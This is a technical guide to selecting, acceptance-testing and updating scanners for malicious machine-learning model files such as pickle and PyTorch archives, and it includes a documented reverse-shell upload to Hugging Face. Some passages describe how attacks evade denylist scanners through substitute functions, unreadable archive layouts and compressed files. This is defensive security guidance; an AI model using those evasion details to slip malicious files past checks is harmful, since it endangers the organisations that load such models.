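MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, reports in its *SAFEAI Full Report* that most organisations run models from outside with little or no way of judging the risk. A scanner helps only if it can read the files in use and people can keep up with its warnings. Both conditions depend on the organisation as much as on the scanner, so the choice begins with the organisation's own models.

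### Formats and loaders in use

The first step is a list of every model that people load, including copies in container images, on shared drives and in the folders where libraries keep downloads. Each entry should record:

- the source and the exact version downloaded
- every file type in the folder, including settings, chat templates and Python scripts
- the library that loads the model, with its version
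- the loader's settings, especially whether PyTorch's weights-only mode is on and whether code from the repository may run

Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024) note in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* that models may belong in an organisation's asset inventory. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, joint guidance from the security agencies of eight countries, recommends a registry of model versions that the organisation has tested and approved. An organisation can use one list as both its model inventory and its registry.

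The list rules out some scanners immediately. For example, a company that uses Keras models cannot rely on PickleScan or Fickling, because neither reads them. The remaining candidates need a trial, because a scanner that supports a file extension may still fail to unpack some files with that extension. Someone should run each candidate on one harmless file for every combination of format and loader on the list, and check that the output includes the content inside the archive. The trial takes an afternoon at most.

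Some file types may have no suitable scanner. Hugging Face labelled two Skops attacks "Safe" when none of its scanners could read the format, so file types that no scanner covers need their own rule, such as blocking or manual review.

### Banning pickle files or scanning them

An organisation that accepts no pickle files needs a much simpler scanner, so it should settle this question before it compares products.

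The security company Checkmarx argues for a ban. Its researchers reported a harmful function missing from PickleScan's denylist, and after the maintainer added it, they found others. Checkmarx's *Free Hugs* concludes that model scanners "simply cannot be trusted", because no denylist can keep up with a language as large as Python. It also doubts that allowlists would work, because real models need too many different classes. It advises using only formats such as SafeTensors, reviewing any code that comes with a model, and rejecting models that require the user to trust that code.

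The argument against denylists is sound, and Liu and colleagues' 133 working substitutes support it. But Checkmarx tested only PickleScan and ModelScan, so its findings are weak evidence about scanners that track the pickle machine's state or monitor what a model does.

A ban would block some models that people need. Qin and colleagues found that pickle files are still common. Many of these files need more than a restricted loader allows. The weights-only mode rejected 95 of PickleBall's 252 harmless models, but only 54 of 3,000 popular text-generation models.

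Neither figure measures how disruptive a ban on pickle files would be. A ban also excludes pickles that a restricted loader would have accepted, so it is more disruptive than these numbers suggest. But many publishers offer a SafeTensors copy beside the pickle, so the organisation can often switch without losing access to the model. The relevant number is how many models the organisation needs that exist only as pickle, which it can count from its own list.

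A total ban may also fail in practice, because an engineer who needs a banned model can load it on a laptop where it won't be scanned. *Bypassing picklescan*, from Sonatype, another security company, recommends using safer formats where possible and loading unavoidable pickles only in an isolated environment with restricted permissions.

For most organisations, the best policy is probably a ban with exceptions. Someone who asks for a pickle-only model can work through these options in order:

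1. Look for a SafeTensors copy from the same publisher.
2. Load the pickle in weights-only mode.
3. Convert it once, on an isolated machine with no credentials or network access, and keep only the SafeTensors copy. A malicious pickle could still tamper with the weights during conversion, but it could not put code into the copy. This works only if a trusted library supplies the model's structure.
4. Send the file to the scanner and, if the scanner flags it, to a person.

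If only two or three files a month reach the fourth step, an organisation could review them all by hand, and its choice of pickle scanner would hardly matter.

### Official guidance

Government bodies differ more in emphasis than in substance. Booth and colleagues, one of whom works at the US cyber defence agency CISA, wrote a 2024 document for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They give high priority to scanning and thoroughly testing outside models before use, and to scanning all models for malware, vulnerabilities and backdoors. They also recommend frequent, mostly automated repeat scans. They list safer file formats only as something to consider, under a low-priority task. File scanners can't meet all of these recommendations, because none can rule out a backdoor in trained weights.

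NCSC New Zealand and its partners first recommend formats that contain no executable content, along with loader settings such as weights-only, and say that these rarely have significant downsides. That is true for mainstream language models but not for a company that depends on YOLO. The agencies also mention model scanners, but warn that their effectiveness can be hard to verify and say users should assess it themselves.

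MITRE's ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. Its entry on scanning, as reproduced by PromptRiskDB, recommends checking pickle files for unsafe calls with a scanner that can also handle corrupt files. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software-security advice, prefers SafeTensors to pickle, according to SC Media. SC Media gives the example of a scanner that holds back a contributed file until a person has checked it.

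In a 2025 article for the SANS Internet Storm Center, McRee recommends scanning a model before anyone loads it, after training, and before deployment. The later scans matter because an attacker inside the company could replace a file that was clean on arrival.

Each organisation has to set its own acceptable rates of misses and false alarms, because neither Booth and colleagues nor the eight agencies specify any.

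### Limits to write down before the test

Evaluators should write down the three limits before anyone sees a result, because it is tempting to relax them for a favourite tool.

The limit on false alarms follows from the time available to check them. If N is the number of harmless files that arrive each month, t the hours needed to check one, and H the hours that staff can spare, then

highest tolerable rate = H / (N × t)

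A team that scans 200 pickle files a month, needs half an hour to check each flagged file and has five hours a month for checks can handle a false-alarm rate of at most 5 / (200 × 0.5) = 5%. Unfinished scans count towards this limit because someone has to check those files too. Real attacks are so rare that they barely affect the calculation.

To set a limit on missed attacks, the organisation should decide which of the five attack families could work against its own loaders. A company that never uses joblib, for example, can ignore compressed joblib files. The organisation should accept no misses among the remaining techniques, at least for published attacks, because attackers can read the same papers. If every candidate scanner misses something, the organisation should write down which other defence would stop that attack.

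The third limit is the delay that engineers will accept. eBay's pipeline, which prompted the research in *Beyond F1*, runs its scanners in the background. An organisation that does the same has to block access to each file until its scan finishes, or people will load unchecked models.

### The acceptance test

The malicious samples should come from published collections so that the organisation doesn't have to write its own attacks. PickleBall's files, eBay's benchmark, and Ali and Case's set of evasion techniques are public and together cover the main pickle families, but state-dependent attacks have to come from Qin and colleagues' benchmark. The test should include every relevant family, even if some have only two or three samples.

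Static scanners can be tested with harmless payloads, such as a command that prints a word, because they inspect the file without running it. Samples for a dynamic scanner can try to read a login key, as Ali and Case's did, but the key should be a dummy. Published collections also contain real malware, so all tests should run on isolated machines with no real credentials, nothing else of value and no access to the company network. This includes tests of static scanners, since a malformed file can crash one, as Cisco found with its own.

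The harmless files should come from the organisation's own stock and include awkward ones, such as old models and models with custom classes. If everything in the stock has already passed PickleScan, the test will understate PickleScan's false alarms, so it should also include harmless files that PickleScan rejected in the past. When a scanner flags a file from the stock, someone has to check the file before calling it a false alarm.

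*Beyond F1* is a good model for keeping records. Lan and colleagues finalized the label of every file before scanning, recorded fingerprints, scanner versions and raw output, and confirmed afterwards that no run was missing or duplicated.

Settings matter as much as versions, as Fickling's two allowlists show, so the organisation should test the exact command it will use in production. If a scanner relies on a language model, the choice of model is also a setting, and each file needs several runs because the verdict can change between runs.

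Most scanners will need some adjustment after the first results, and the files used to adjust a scanner can no longer give a fair false-alarm rate. The simplest solution is to set aside half of the harmless files at the start and use them only for the final run.

### How many samples are enough

Suppose a scanner misses a share p of all attacks. The chance that it catches n independent samples in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score:

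(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a scanner misses nothing in n independent samples, its miss rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. DITTO missed none of the 92 malicious files in PickleBench (Qin), so the rule gives an upper bound of 3/92, or about 3.3%.

| Independent samples, none missed | Miss rate is probably below |
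|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 92 | 3.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

These values are exact, and the shortcut is slightly too pessimistic for small samples. The 3 in the shortcut becomes about 4.7 if the scanner misses one sample and 6.3 if it misses two. The same arithmetic works for false alarms, so a team that wants to show a rate below 1% needs to scan about 300 harmless files without an alarm.

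All this assumes the samples are independent, and files from one attack family usually are not. If a scanner treats a thousand files alike, they count as one sample, and detecting one sample is compatible with a miss rate of up to 95%.

Partial similarity matters as well. If the samples come in groups of m, and ρ measures how strongly verdicts within a group agree (0 for not at all, 1 for always), then

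effective number of samples ≈ n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With 300 files in five groups of 60, the effective number is 5 if ρ is 1 and about 10 if ρ is 0.5. The limit on the miss rate is then 45% or 26%, compared with 1% for 300 independent files. A test without misses provides no way to estimate ρ, so the cautious choice is to count each group once.

Which attacks belong in the same group depends on how the scanner works. A denylist needs an entry for each function, so 57 attacks that use 57 different functions count as separate cases. They are close to a single case for a short allowlist, which blocks them all with one rule. The 92 files in PickleBench (Qin) probably contain far fewer than 92 independent cases for any scanner, so the true limit for DITTO is correspondingly higher than 3.3%.

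The formula also assumes that future attacks will resemble the samples. Attackers pick whatever gets past the scanner, so the result is a limit only for known kinds of attack.

### Scans that do not finish

The results should give separate counts of the malicious files that the scanner flagged, passed or gave no verdict on, and the same three counts for harmless files. In production, the pipeline should block every file without a verdict until a person has reviewed it.

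Lan and colleagues tested the scanners separately from the pipeline around them. That was sensible for a benchmark, but it leaves out the script that reads the scanner's output, and that script can easily record an unfinished scan as a pass.

The last part of the acceptance test should send a few problem files through the real pipeline: a truncated file, one in an unsupported format, and one that takes longer to scan than the time limit allows. The test passes only if the pipeline blocks all of them and somebody gets a message. Stopping the scanner is also a useful way to check that no files get through while it is down.

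### Running times

Three studies have timed the same scanners and got very different results. All figures are seconds per file or model.

| Tool | *Beyond F1*, median | Ali and Case, median | Ali and Case, average | Qin and colleagues, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fickling | 0.065 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| PickleScan | Not tested | 0.07 | 3.26 | 0.21 |
| ModelAudit | 0.96 | 2.45 | 5.60 | Not tested |
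| ModelScan | 14.30 | 2.33 | 3.44 | 0.16 |
| DynaHug | Not tested | 3.54 | 9.55 | Not tested |
| DITTO | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 4.21 |
| ModelShield | Not tested | 12.34 | 17.79 | Not tested |

ModelScan is the slowest static scanner in one study and the fastest in another, and its times differ almost 90-fold between the two. Start-up time probably explains much of the difference. Lan and colleagues included the time to launch the scanner for each file, and ModelScan's times hardly varied, which suggests a fixed delay that depends little on the file. Qin and colleagues may have started the tool once and then timed only the scans.

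The test machines also differed. Qin and colleagues used a new MacBook with 48 GB of memory, Ali and Case used virtual machines with four processors and 16 GB, and eBay's hardware is unknown. A scanner that stops before reaching a verdict can also look fast, and ModelScan gave verdicts on only 79% of Qin and colleagues' files. DITTO spends 4.04 of its 4.21 seconds waiting for an outside language model, so its speed depends mostly on that service. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the total fell to 1.13 seconds.

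In Ali and Case's test, PickleScan's median scan time was 0.07 seconds, but a few slow files raised the average to 3.26 seconds. An organisation can use the average to work out how many machines it needs, but its time limit has to allow for the slowest scans. Lan and colleagues gave ModelAudit 10 seconds per file. At least a tenth of ModelAudit's scans in Ali and Case's test took longer, so the same limit on ordinary hub models would leave many scans unfinished. The safest way to set a limit is to time the scanner on the organisation's own largest files.

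Speed should rarely determine which scanner to choose. Even ModelShield could process about 4,856 models a day on one machine, and spending half an hour checking a false alarm takes as long as about 100 of its scans.

### Adding a second scanner or a dynamic scan

Nice concluded that a pass-or-fail rule based on one tool is brittle, but a second tool helps only if it catches files the first one misses. Of Ali and Case's 25 pickle evasion cases, ModelAudit caught 19 and Fickling caught one more. PickleScan and ModelScan caught nothing that those two had missed, and all four tools missed the same five compressed files.

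Two denylists are an especially poor combination. ModelScan caught none of the substituted functions that PickleScan missed. Checkmarx also reports that ModelScan's maintainers copied into their list the fixes that Checkmarx researchers had prompted in PickleScan's.

A second static scanner is worth adding if, in the acceptance test, it catches attacks that the first one misses or doesn't finish scanning, and the combined false alarms stay within the limit.

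A dynamic scan is more likely to catch something new, as ModelShield did with the five compressed files. It makes most sense for organisations that accept pickle files or TensorFlow SavedModels from publishers they do not know. Ali and Case recommend using both static and dynamic scans, because a static scan can catch code that never runs during a dynamic one.

Setting up a dynamic scan takes more work, because the test machine needs the libraries that an attack might depend on. Ali and Case kept five ready-made Python environments, which covered 99.8% of the models in their large scan. An organisation can do better by scanning in a copy of the environment where it will use the model. It should also check the scanner's size limit, because Ali and Case excluded files above 5 GB.

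### An invented example

The following company, its scanners and all their results are invented.

A maker of warehouse cameras downloads 500 models a month: 440 SafeTensors files and 60 pickle-based PyTorch files. For 45 of the 60, the same repository offers a SafeTensors copy, which the company uses instead. The other 15 are object-detection models that exist only as pickle. PyTorch's weights-only mode rejects all of them, and conversion fails because the files contain custom objects.

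The security team has three hours a month to check files by hand. At half an hour each, it can check six of the 15, so it can tolerate a scanner that blocks up to 40% of the harmless ones. The scanner must catch every published attack that the team's loaders would run, and the team accepts a delay of up to an hour.

The team tests three scanners on 60 malicious samples and 180 harmless pickles, which are all the detection models from the past year.

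| | Scanner A (denylist) | Scanner B (short allowlist) | Scanner C (emulator with a language model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files caught (of 60) | 44 | 58 | 60 |
| Malicious files passed as clean | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Malicious files without a verdict | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Harmless files flagged (of 180) | 126 | 180 | 9 |
| Harmless files without a verdict | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Harmless files blocked | 72% | 100% | 7% |
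| Hours of checking per month | 5.4 | 7.5 | 0.5 |

Scanner A exceeds the limits for both misses and false alarms. Scanner B has no misses, but it blocks every file, so the team would have to go back to checking all 15 by hand. Scanner C meets every limit. It sends its traces to an outside company, which is acceptable here because the models are public.

C misses none of the 60 malicious samples, so its miss rate appears to be below 5%. But when the team sorts the samples by the part of C that decides the verdict, it finds only 20 groups, which raises the limit to 14%. The team considers that too high, so it also tries a dynamic scanner, which catches 46 of the 60 malicious files and flags no harmless ones. C had already caught all 46, so the test gives no direct evidence that the dynamic scan adds anything.

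The team still adds the scanner that monitors behaviour, because it is unlikely to miss the same attacks as one that reads instructions. Fifteen scans take less than five minutes a month. Most of the work is the two days needed to build an isolated machine with the detection library installed.

The company now rejects pickle files by default, with an exception for the detection models. Both scanners check each of these models, and the pipeline blocks any file that either scanner flags or fails to finish scanning. Engineers load only the approved copy from the company's own store. If the publishers release SafeTensors versions, the company will end the exception.

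## Updating the scanner as new attacks are published

An acceptance test shows how well a scanner handles the attacks known on the day of the test. Researchers keep publishing new attacks, and attackers can read what they publish. The exposure window is the time between an attack's publication and when the organisation's scanner first catches it. Advisories, release dates and one well-documented attack on Hugging Face give a fair idea of how long this window lasts.

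### A published technique in a real attack

In an August 2025 preprint, Liu and colleagues described 22 loading paths, one of which uses an old TAR layout for PyTorch files. PyTorch deprecated this layout in version 1.6 and no longer saves files in it, but its loader still opens files that use it. All four scanners in the study missed an attack packed this way.

On 27 March 2026, about seven months later, somebody uploaded a file of this kind to Hugging Face and presented it as a Qwen2 language model. Loading it opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the victim's computer. Ali and Case found the model with ModelShield three days after the upload. By then it had 108 downloads, and none of the hub's scanners had flagged it. Hugging Face removed it within two days of their report, and Amazon, which hosted the attacker's server, also took action. Ali and Case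 know of no earlier real attack that used this technique.

Any scanner that could read the file should have caught the attack easily, because the pickle's only call was to a function for running system commands that all four static scanners in Ali and Case's tests recognise. But PickleScan 1.0.4, ModelScan 0.8.8 and Fickling 0.1.11 missed an attack in the TAR layout, which ModelAudit 0.2.45 caught. ModelAudit also caught all nine PyTorch files among the 41 malicious models from the large scan, and those nine should include the reverse shell.

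Chhabria's comparison, from the same month as the upload, also lists ModelAudit as the only one of the four scanners that reads TAR archives. So a free scanner that could read the file existed at about the time of the attack, though it had a high false-positive rate. PickleScan 1.0.5, released since then, may read the layout, but Ali and Case did not test it.

### How quickly fixes arrive

JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes three flaws in PickleScan, all rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity:

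- PickleScan trusted the file extension. If an ordinary pickle had a PyTorch extension, the scan ended in an error, while PyTorch looked at the contents and loaded the file.
- A wrong checksum inside a ZIP archive stopped the scan. PyTorch skips that check.
- PickleScan compared complete module names, so an import from a submodule of a blocked package got the middle rating, "suspicious", instead of "dangerous".

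JFrog reported the flaws on 29 June 2025. Matthieu Maitre fixed all three in version 0.0.31 on 2 September, 65 days later.

News of the fix spread slowly. GitLab's *CVE-2025-10155* (2025) described the first flaw on 10 September, followed by NIST's *CVE-2025-10155* (2025) on 17 September and JFrog's *XRAY-720936* (2025) on 21 September. JFrog's detailed article came out on 2 December. An organisation that learned of the flaw from the article and updated the same day would have been using a scanner with a publicly known weakness for 83 days.

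In other recent cases, too, the fix came out shortly before the advisory. The security company Snyk lists each version's release date and known flaws on two pages, *picklescan* and *fickling*. The advisory dates for Fickling come from Lutra Security's *Fickling has Static Analysis Bypass via Incomplete Dangerous Module Blocklist* (2026), OSV's *GHSA-mhc9-48gj-9gp3* (2026) and Snyk's *Improperly Implemented Security Check for Standard* (2026). Chhabria gives the date for the last row.

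| Scanner | Flaw | Fix released | Public advisory | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | File extension | 2 September 2025 (0.0.31) | 10 September 2025 | 8 |
| Fickling | Modules missing from its denylist | 9 January 2026 (0.1.7) | 10 January 2026 | 1 |
| Fickling | More modules missing from its denylist | 21 February 2026 (0.1.8) | 25 February 2026 | 4 |
| Fickling | Fault in a safety-check function | 3 March 2026 (0.1.9) | 4 March 2026 | 1 |
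| PickleScan | Three gaps in its denylist | 2 March 2026 (1.0.4) | 3 March 2026 | 1 |

An organisation that installed each release on the day it came out would have closed all of these gaps before the advisories appeared, largely because of coordinated disclosure, the practice of withholding details until the maintainer has a fix ready. But the preprint by Liu and colleagues appeared while some of its techniques still worked, so PickleScan users could not have closed the TAR gap by updating.

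The table does not show how long the maintainers took to fix each flaw, because only JFrog gives the date it reported one. Promptfoo's security policy for ModelAudit sets a target of 30 days for critical flaws and 30 to 60 days for high-severity ones. The 65 days PickleScan took to fix three critical flaws would have missed that target by more than a month. But Promptfoo calls these targets, not guarantees, and it released ModelAudit as a standalone open-source project only in March 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how well it meets them.

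Less public information is available about ModelScan's updates. Protect AI released version 0.8.7 on 10 September 2025, and the newest version in any of the tests is 0.8.8. PickleScan had ten releases between November 2025 and July 2026. According to the changelog on the site of Safety CLI, a company that tracks flaws in Python packages, PickleScan's author, Maitre, copied a PickleScan change into ModelScan 0.8.1. ModelScan users may therefore have to wait for PickleScan's fix and then for somebody to copy it.

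An old scanner goes out of date quickly. The table gives Snyk's count of the flaws now known in some PickleScan versions.

| PickleScan version | Released | Known flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0.32 | 14 November 2025 | 20 |
| 0.0.33 | 26 December 2025 | 9 |
| 0.0.35 | 7 January 2026 | 6 |
| 1.0.2 | 10 February 2026 | 4 |
| 1.0.3 | 16 February 2026 | 3 |
| 1.0.4 | 2 March 2026 | 0 |

Less than four months after version 0.0.32 was released, anyone still using it had a scanner with 20 published flaws that later versions had fixed. Over much the same period, Fickling went from 12 known flaws in version 0.1.5 to none in 0.1.9, by Snyk's count. Its developers had released nothing between March 2024 and July 2025.

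### What advisories leave out

Snyk lists no known flaws in PickleScan 1.0.4, but in Ali and Case's tests that version missed the TAR file and several other techniques that Liu and colleagues had described months before its release. Advisory databases list what someone has reported as a vulnerability, and a format the scanner has never supported may look more like a missing feature. An organisation that watched only advisories would have had no warning about the packaging used in the reverse-shell attack.

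The databases also differ. Snyk lists 63 flaws in PickleScan across all versions, while stack.watch's *Picklescan Mmaitre314 Picklescan* lists 22 for 2025 and 2026 and notes that some may appear under another product name. Some flaws have no CVE number, the standard identifier for vulnerabilities. Snyk gives none for the flaw fixed in Fickling 0.1.9, so an alert that filters by CVE number could miss it.

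Snyk's page also shows no flaws in Fickling 0.1.10 and 0.1.11, perhaps because it was not up to date. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-14534* describes a flaw in every version up to 0.1.10, and the security tracker of NixOS, a Linux distribution, lists another in versions up to 0.1.11. The second flaw lets one of Fickling's checks switch off another, though each works correctly on its own. This disables the allowlist for machine-learning files, so Fickling can rate a dangerous file "likely safe". Allowlists therefore need regular testing too, because the code that applies a correct list can still be wrong.

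### Gaps that stay open

Some gaps will stay open, such as TorchServe's nested archives, which its team considers intentional. NVIDIA left a NeMo route open and listed it in a risk register for review after a year. When Liu and colleagues wrote their paper, more than 40 of their other reports to Protect AI were still awaiting review.

When a maintainer refuses to change something, an organisation knows not to wait for a fix. If the maintainer regards a risky loading path as a feature, the organisation has to make its temporary block on such files permanent or accept them only from publishers it trusts. If the maintainer postpones a fix, the organisation can put the review date in its own calendar.

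Even a prompt fix may close only one of many gaps. According to its CVE record, the Fickling flaw CVE-2026-14534 has the same root cause as three earlier ones, which is that standard Python modules were missing from the denylist. PickleScan has also had repeated problems with ZIP files. In 2025, Sonatype, JFrog, and Liu and colleagues each found different ZIP files that PyTorch opens but PickleScan cannot scan properly. It was reasonable to expect more such flaws after the first.

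Maintainers and researchers can also disagree about what is wrong. Chhabria describes the flaw fixed in Fickling 0.1.8 as a bypass of all five of the tool's safety interfaces. Fickling's maintainers replied in the OSV entry that the analysis "works as intended", but added the missing modules to the denylist anyway. An organisation can run a sample through its own scanner and check the verdict instead of taking sides.

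### Three delays

The exposure window consists of three delays:

exposure window = (publication to fix) + (fix to installation) + (installation to rescan)

The third delay applies only to models already in the organisation's store. Once the new version is running, it checks new downloads, but a malicious model that the old version approved stays in use until somebody scans it again.

The first delay is negative when a flaw is fixed before it is published. GitLab published the PickleScan file-extension flaw eight days after the fix, so organisations had eight days to update before the public knew. A company that installs scanner updates on the first day of each quarter and rescans its store on the last day of the year would have installed version 0.0.31 on 1 October 2025 and rescanned on 31 December.

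| Delay | Days |
|---|---|
| Publication to fix | −8 |
| Fix to installation | 29 |
| Installation to rescan | 91 |
| Exposure window | 112 |

Once maintainers have released a fix, the remaining delay comes entirely from the company's own update schedule. With the TAR technique, the delay came before that point, since PickleScan still couldn't read the file seven months after publication. More frequent updates therefore help with denylist gaps and parser errors that maintainers have fixed, but other cases need a block or a different scanner.

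Installing an update can also depend on others. NixOS's tracker lists CVE-2026-14534 as "untriaged", so people who install Fickling through that distribution may have to wait for its packagers. An organisation that uses a scanner inside another product should ask the vendor which version it contains and how soon the vendor passes on fixes.

### The update routine

The routine depends on a regression set, a fixed collection of malicious and harmless files on which the organisation runs every new scanner version. The files from the acceptance test are a good start. One named person should be responsible for the following steps:

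1. Watch the sources. Once a week, check the release pages and security advisories of the scanner and of every loader in use, at least one vulnerability database, and the blogs of companies that research model files, such as JFrog, Sonatype, Checkmarx and Promptfoo. New research papers also belong on the list, because the TAR technique first appeared in one.
2. Check whether the attack affects a format or loader in the inventory. A company that never uses joblib can record a joblib attack and stop there.
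3. Add a harmless sample of the attack to the regression set. Researchers often publish one.
4. Run the current scanner version on the sample and read the reason for any alert. An alert about an unrelated part of the file counts as a miss.
5. If the scanner misses the sample, apply a temporary block.
6. Install the fixed version on a test machine and run it on the malicious half of the regression set, to confirm that it catches the new sample and still catches the old ones.
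7. Run it on the harmless half and compare the false alarms with the limit from the acceptance test.
8. Put the new version into use, rescan the store, and lift the temporary block.

PickleScan's developers follow a similar order when they extend its denylist. They create a sample file, add a test, confirm that the test fails, change the list, and confirm that the test passes. Seeing the failure first is important because if the old version already caught the sample, a pass with the new version would not show that the change worked. They also name sample files after the advisory, which makes it easy to see later why each file is in the set.

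#### Temporary blocks

A temporary block should be as narrow as possible while still stopping the attack. For the TAR technique, an organisation could have rejected every PyTorch file in the old layout from August 2025. This would probably have caused little disruption, since PyTorch no longer saves files that way, and a search of the organisation's own store would have shown whether any model still needed the old layout. The rule has to check the file's contents rather than its name, because the reverse-shell file had the usual name for PyTorch weights and PyTorch itself uses the contents to identify the layout.

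Permanent rules can make some temporary blocks unnecessary. Of the three flaws that JFrog found in PickleScan, two stopped the scan and the third gave the middle rating, so an organisation that blocked unfinished scans and unknown imports should have been safe from all three before anyone published them. JFrog recommends blocking unfinished scans and removing any model whose scan fails for any reason. Blocking unknown imports would block many files, because 31% of the pickle files in Qin and colleagues' count had the middle rating.

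If no version of the scanner catches the sample, the organisation can look for another tool that has been shown to detect that family of attacks. For the TAR file, that tool would have been ModelAudit, and the organisation could limit false alarms by using it only on archives that its main scanner can't read.

#### Rescanning the store

Rescanning takes little machine time. At DITTO's average of 4.2 seconds per file, a store of 10,000 files takes about 12 hours on one machine, and at ModelAudit's average of 5.6 seconds it takes about 16. Checking the alarms by hand could take much longer. The organisation should record each file's fingerprint, the scanner version, the verdict and the result of any manual check, so that after an update people need to look only at files whose verdict has changed. If the machines are busy, the organisation can first rescan files in the formats that the new attack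 uses and models from little-known publishers.

Deleting a malicious model found in a rescan is not enough, because somebody may already have loaded it. The organisation should use its inventory to find the machines that loaded it, replace the passwords and access keys stored on them, and search its network logs for connections to the attacker's server. Ali and Case published the address that the reverse shell contacted, so any company can check its logs for it.

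### Changing the language model inside a scanner

Replacing a scanner's language model can change its behavior even if its code stays the same. Qin and colleagues replaced the language model in DITTO with two others and changed nothing else. The table shows the results on PickleBench (Qin).

| Language model | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (default) | 0 | 7 | 4.2 |
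| GPT-4.1-nano | 24 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |

GPT-4.1-nano would look like an improvement in daily use, because scans ran almost three times as fast and false alarms fell by more than half. Nobody would notice the 24 misses, since a missed attack produces no alert. Even a small regression set would probably reveal the problem. GPT-4.1-nano caught 68 of the 92 malicious files, so the chance that it would catch ten files drawn at random is about

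(68 / 92)¹⁰ = 5%

Ten samples would therefore expose at least one miss about 95% of the time.

The files that GPT-4.1-nano passed were harmless demonstrations, however, and a regression set made up of such files would fail a language model that might have recognised a real theft. For scanners that judge what a file is for, the set should therefore also include samples that try to read a dummy login key, like those used for dynamic scanners.

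An organisation should treat a new language model as a new scanner version and repeat the routine from the sixth step. It should also record the model's exact version, the instructions it receives, its settings and the company that hosts it. Qin and colleagues used a dated version, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731. A hosting company may replace the model behind an undated name, so the organisation should run the regression set on a schedule as well as after known changes.

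### Other changes that need a new test

Changes to the software around a scanner can also affect its verdicts. DITTO takes its allowlist from the installed version of PyTorch, so a PyTorch upgrade changes which imports it examines. Chhabria warns that upgrading Python or a machine-learning library changes the instructions in saved models, and that a scanner with an allowlist may then flag harmless models. The harmless half of the regression set therefore needs some recently saved models.

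A change in another library can also silently stop a scanner from working. *PoC for Huntr Report*, an individual's report on Hugging Face, describes how, after a change in NumPy, ModelScan reported no issues in NumPy files it had not scanned. A pipeline that counts only issues would pass those files. The regression set would catch this if somebody runs it after library upgrades and it contains a malicious file in every format in use.

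Local changes to an allowlist carry a different risk. Trail of Bits plans to keep expanding Fickling's list, and users can add imports of their own to stop a false alarm. According to Trail of Bits, an import is safe only if it meets four conditions:

- It cannot run code or lead to code being run.
- It cannot read or set the attributes or items of an object.
- It cannot import other objects or get hold of ones already loaded.
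- It cannot start another round of unpickling or similar loading.

The second condition rules out getattr, which many harmless YOLO models need. An engineer can approve an individual YOLO file by its fingerprint instead of adding getattr to the list. This is safer because the exception covers only that file and ends when the file changes.
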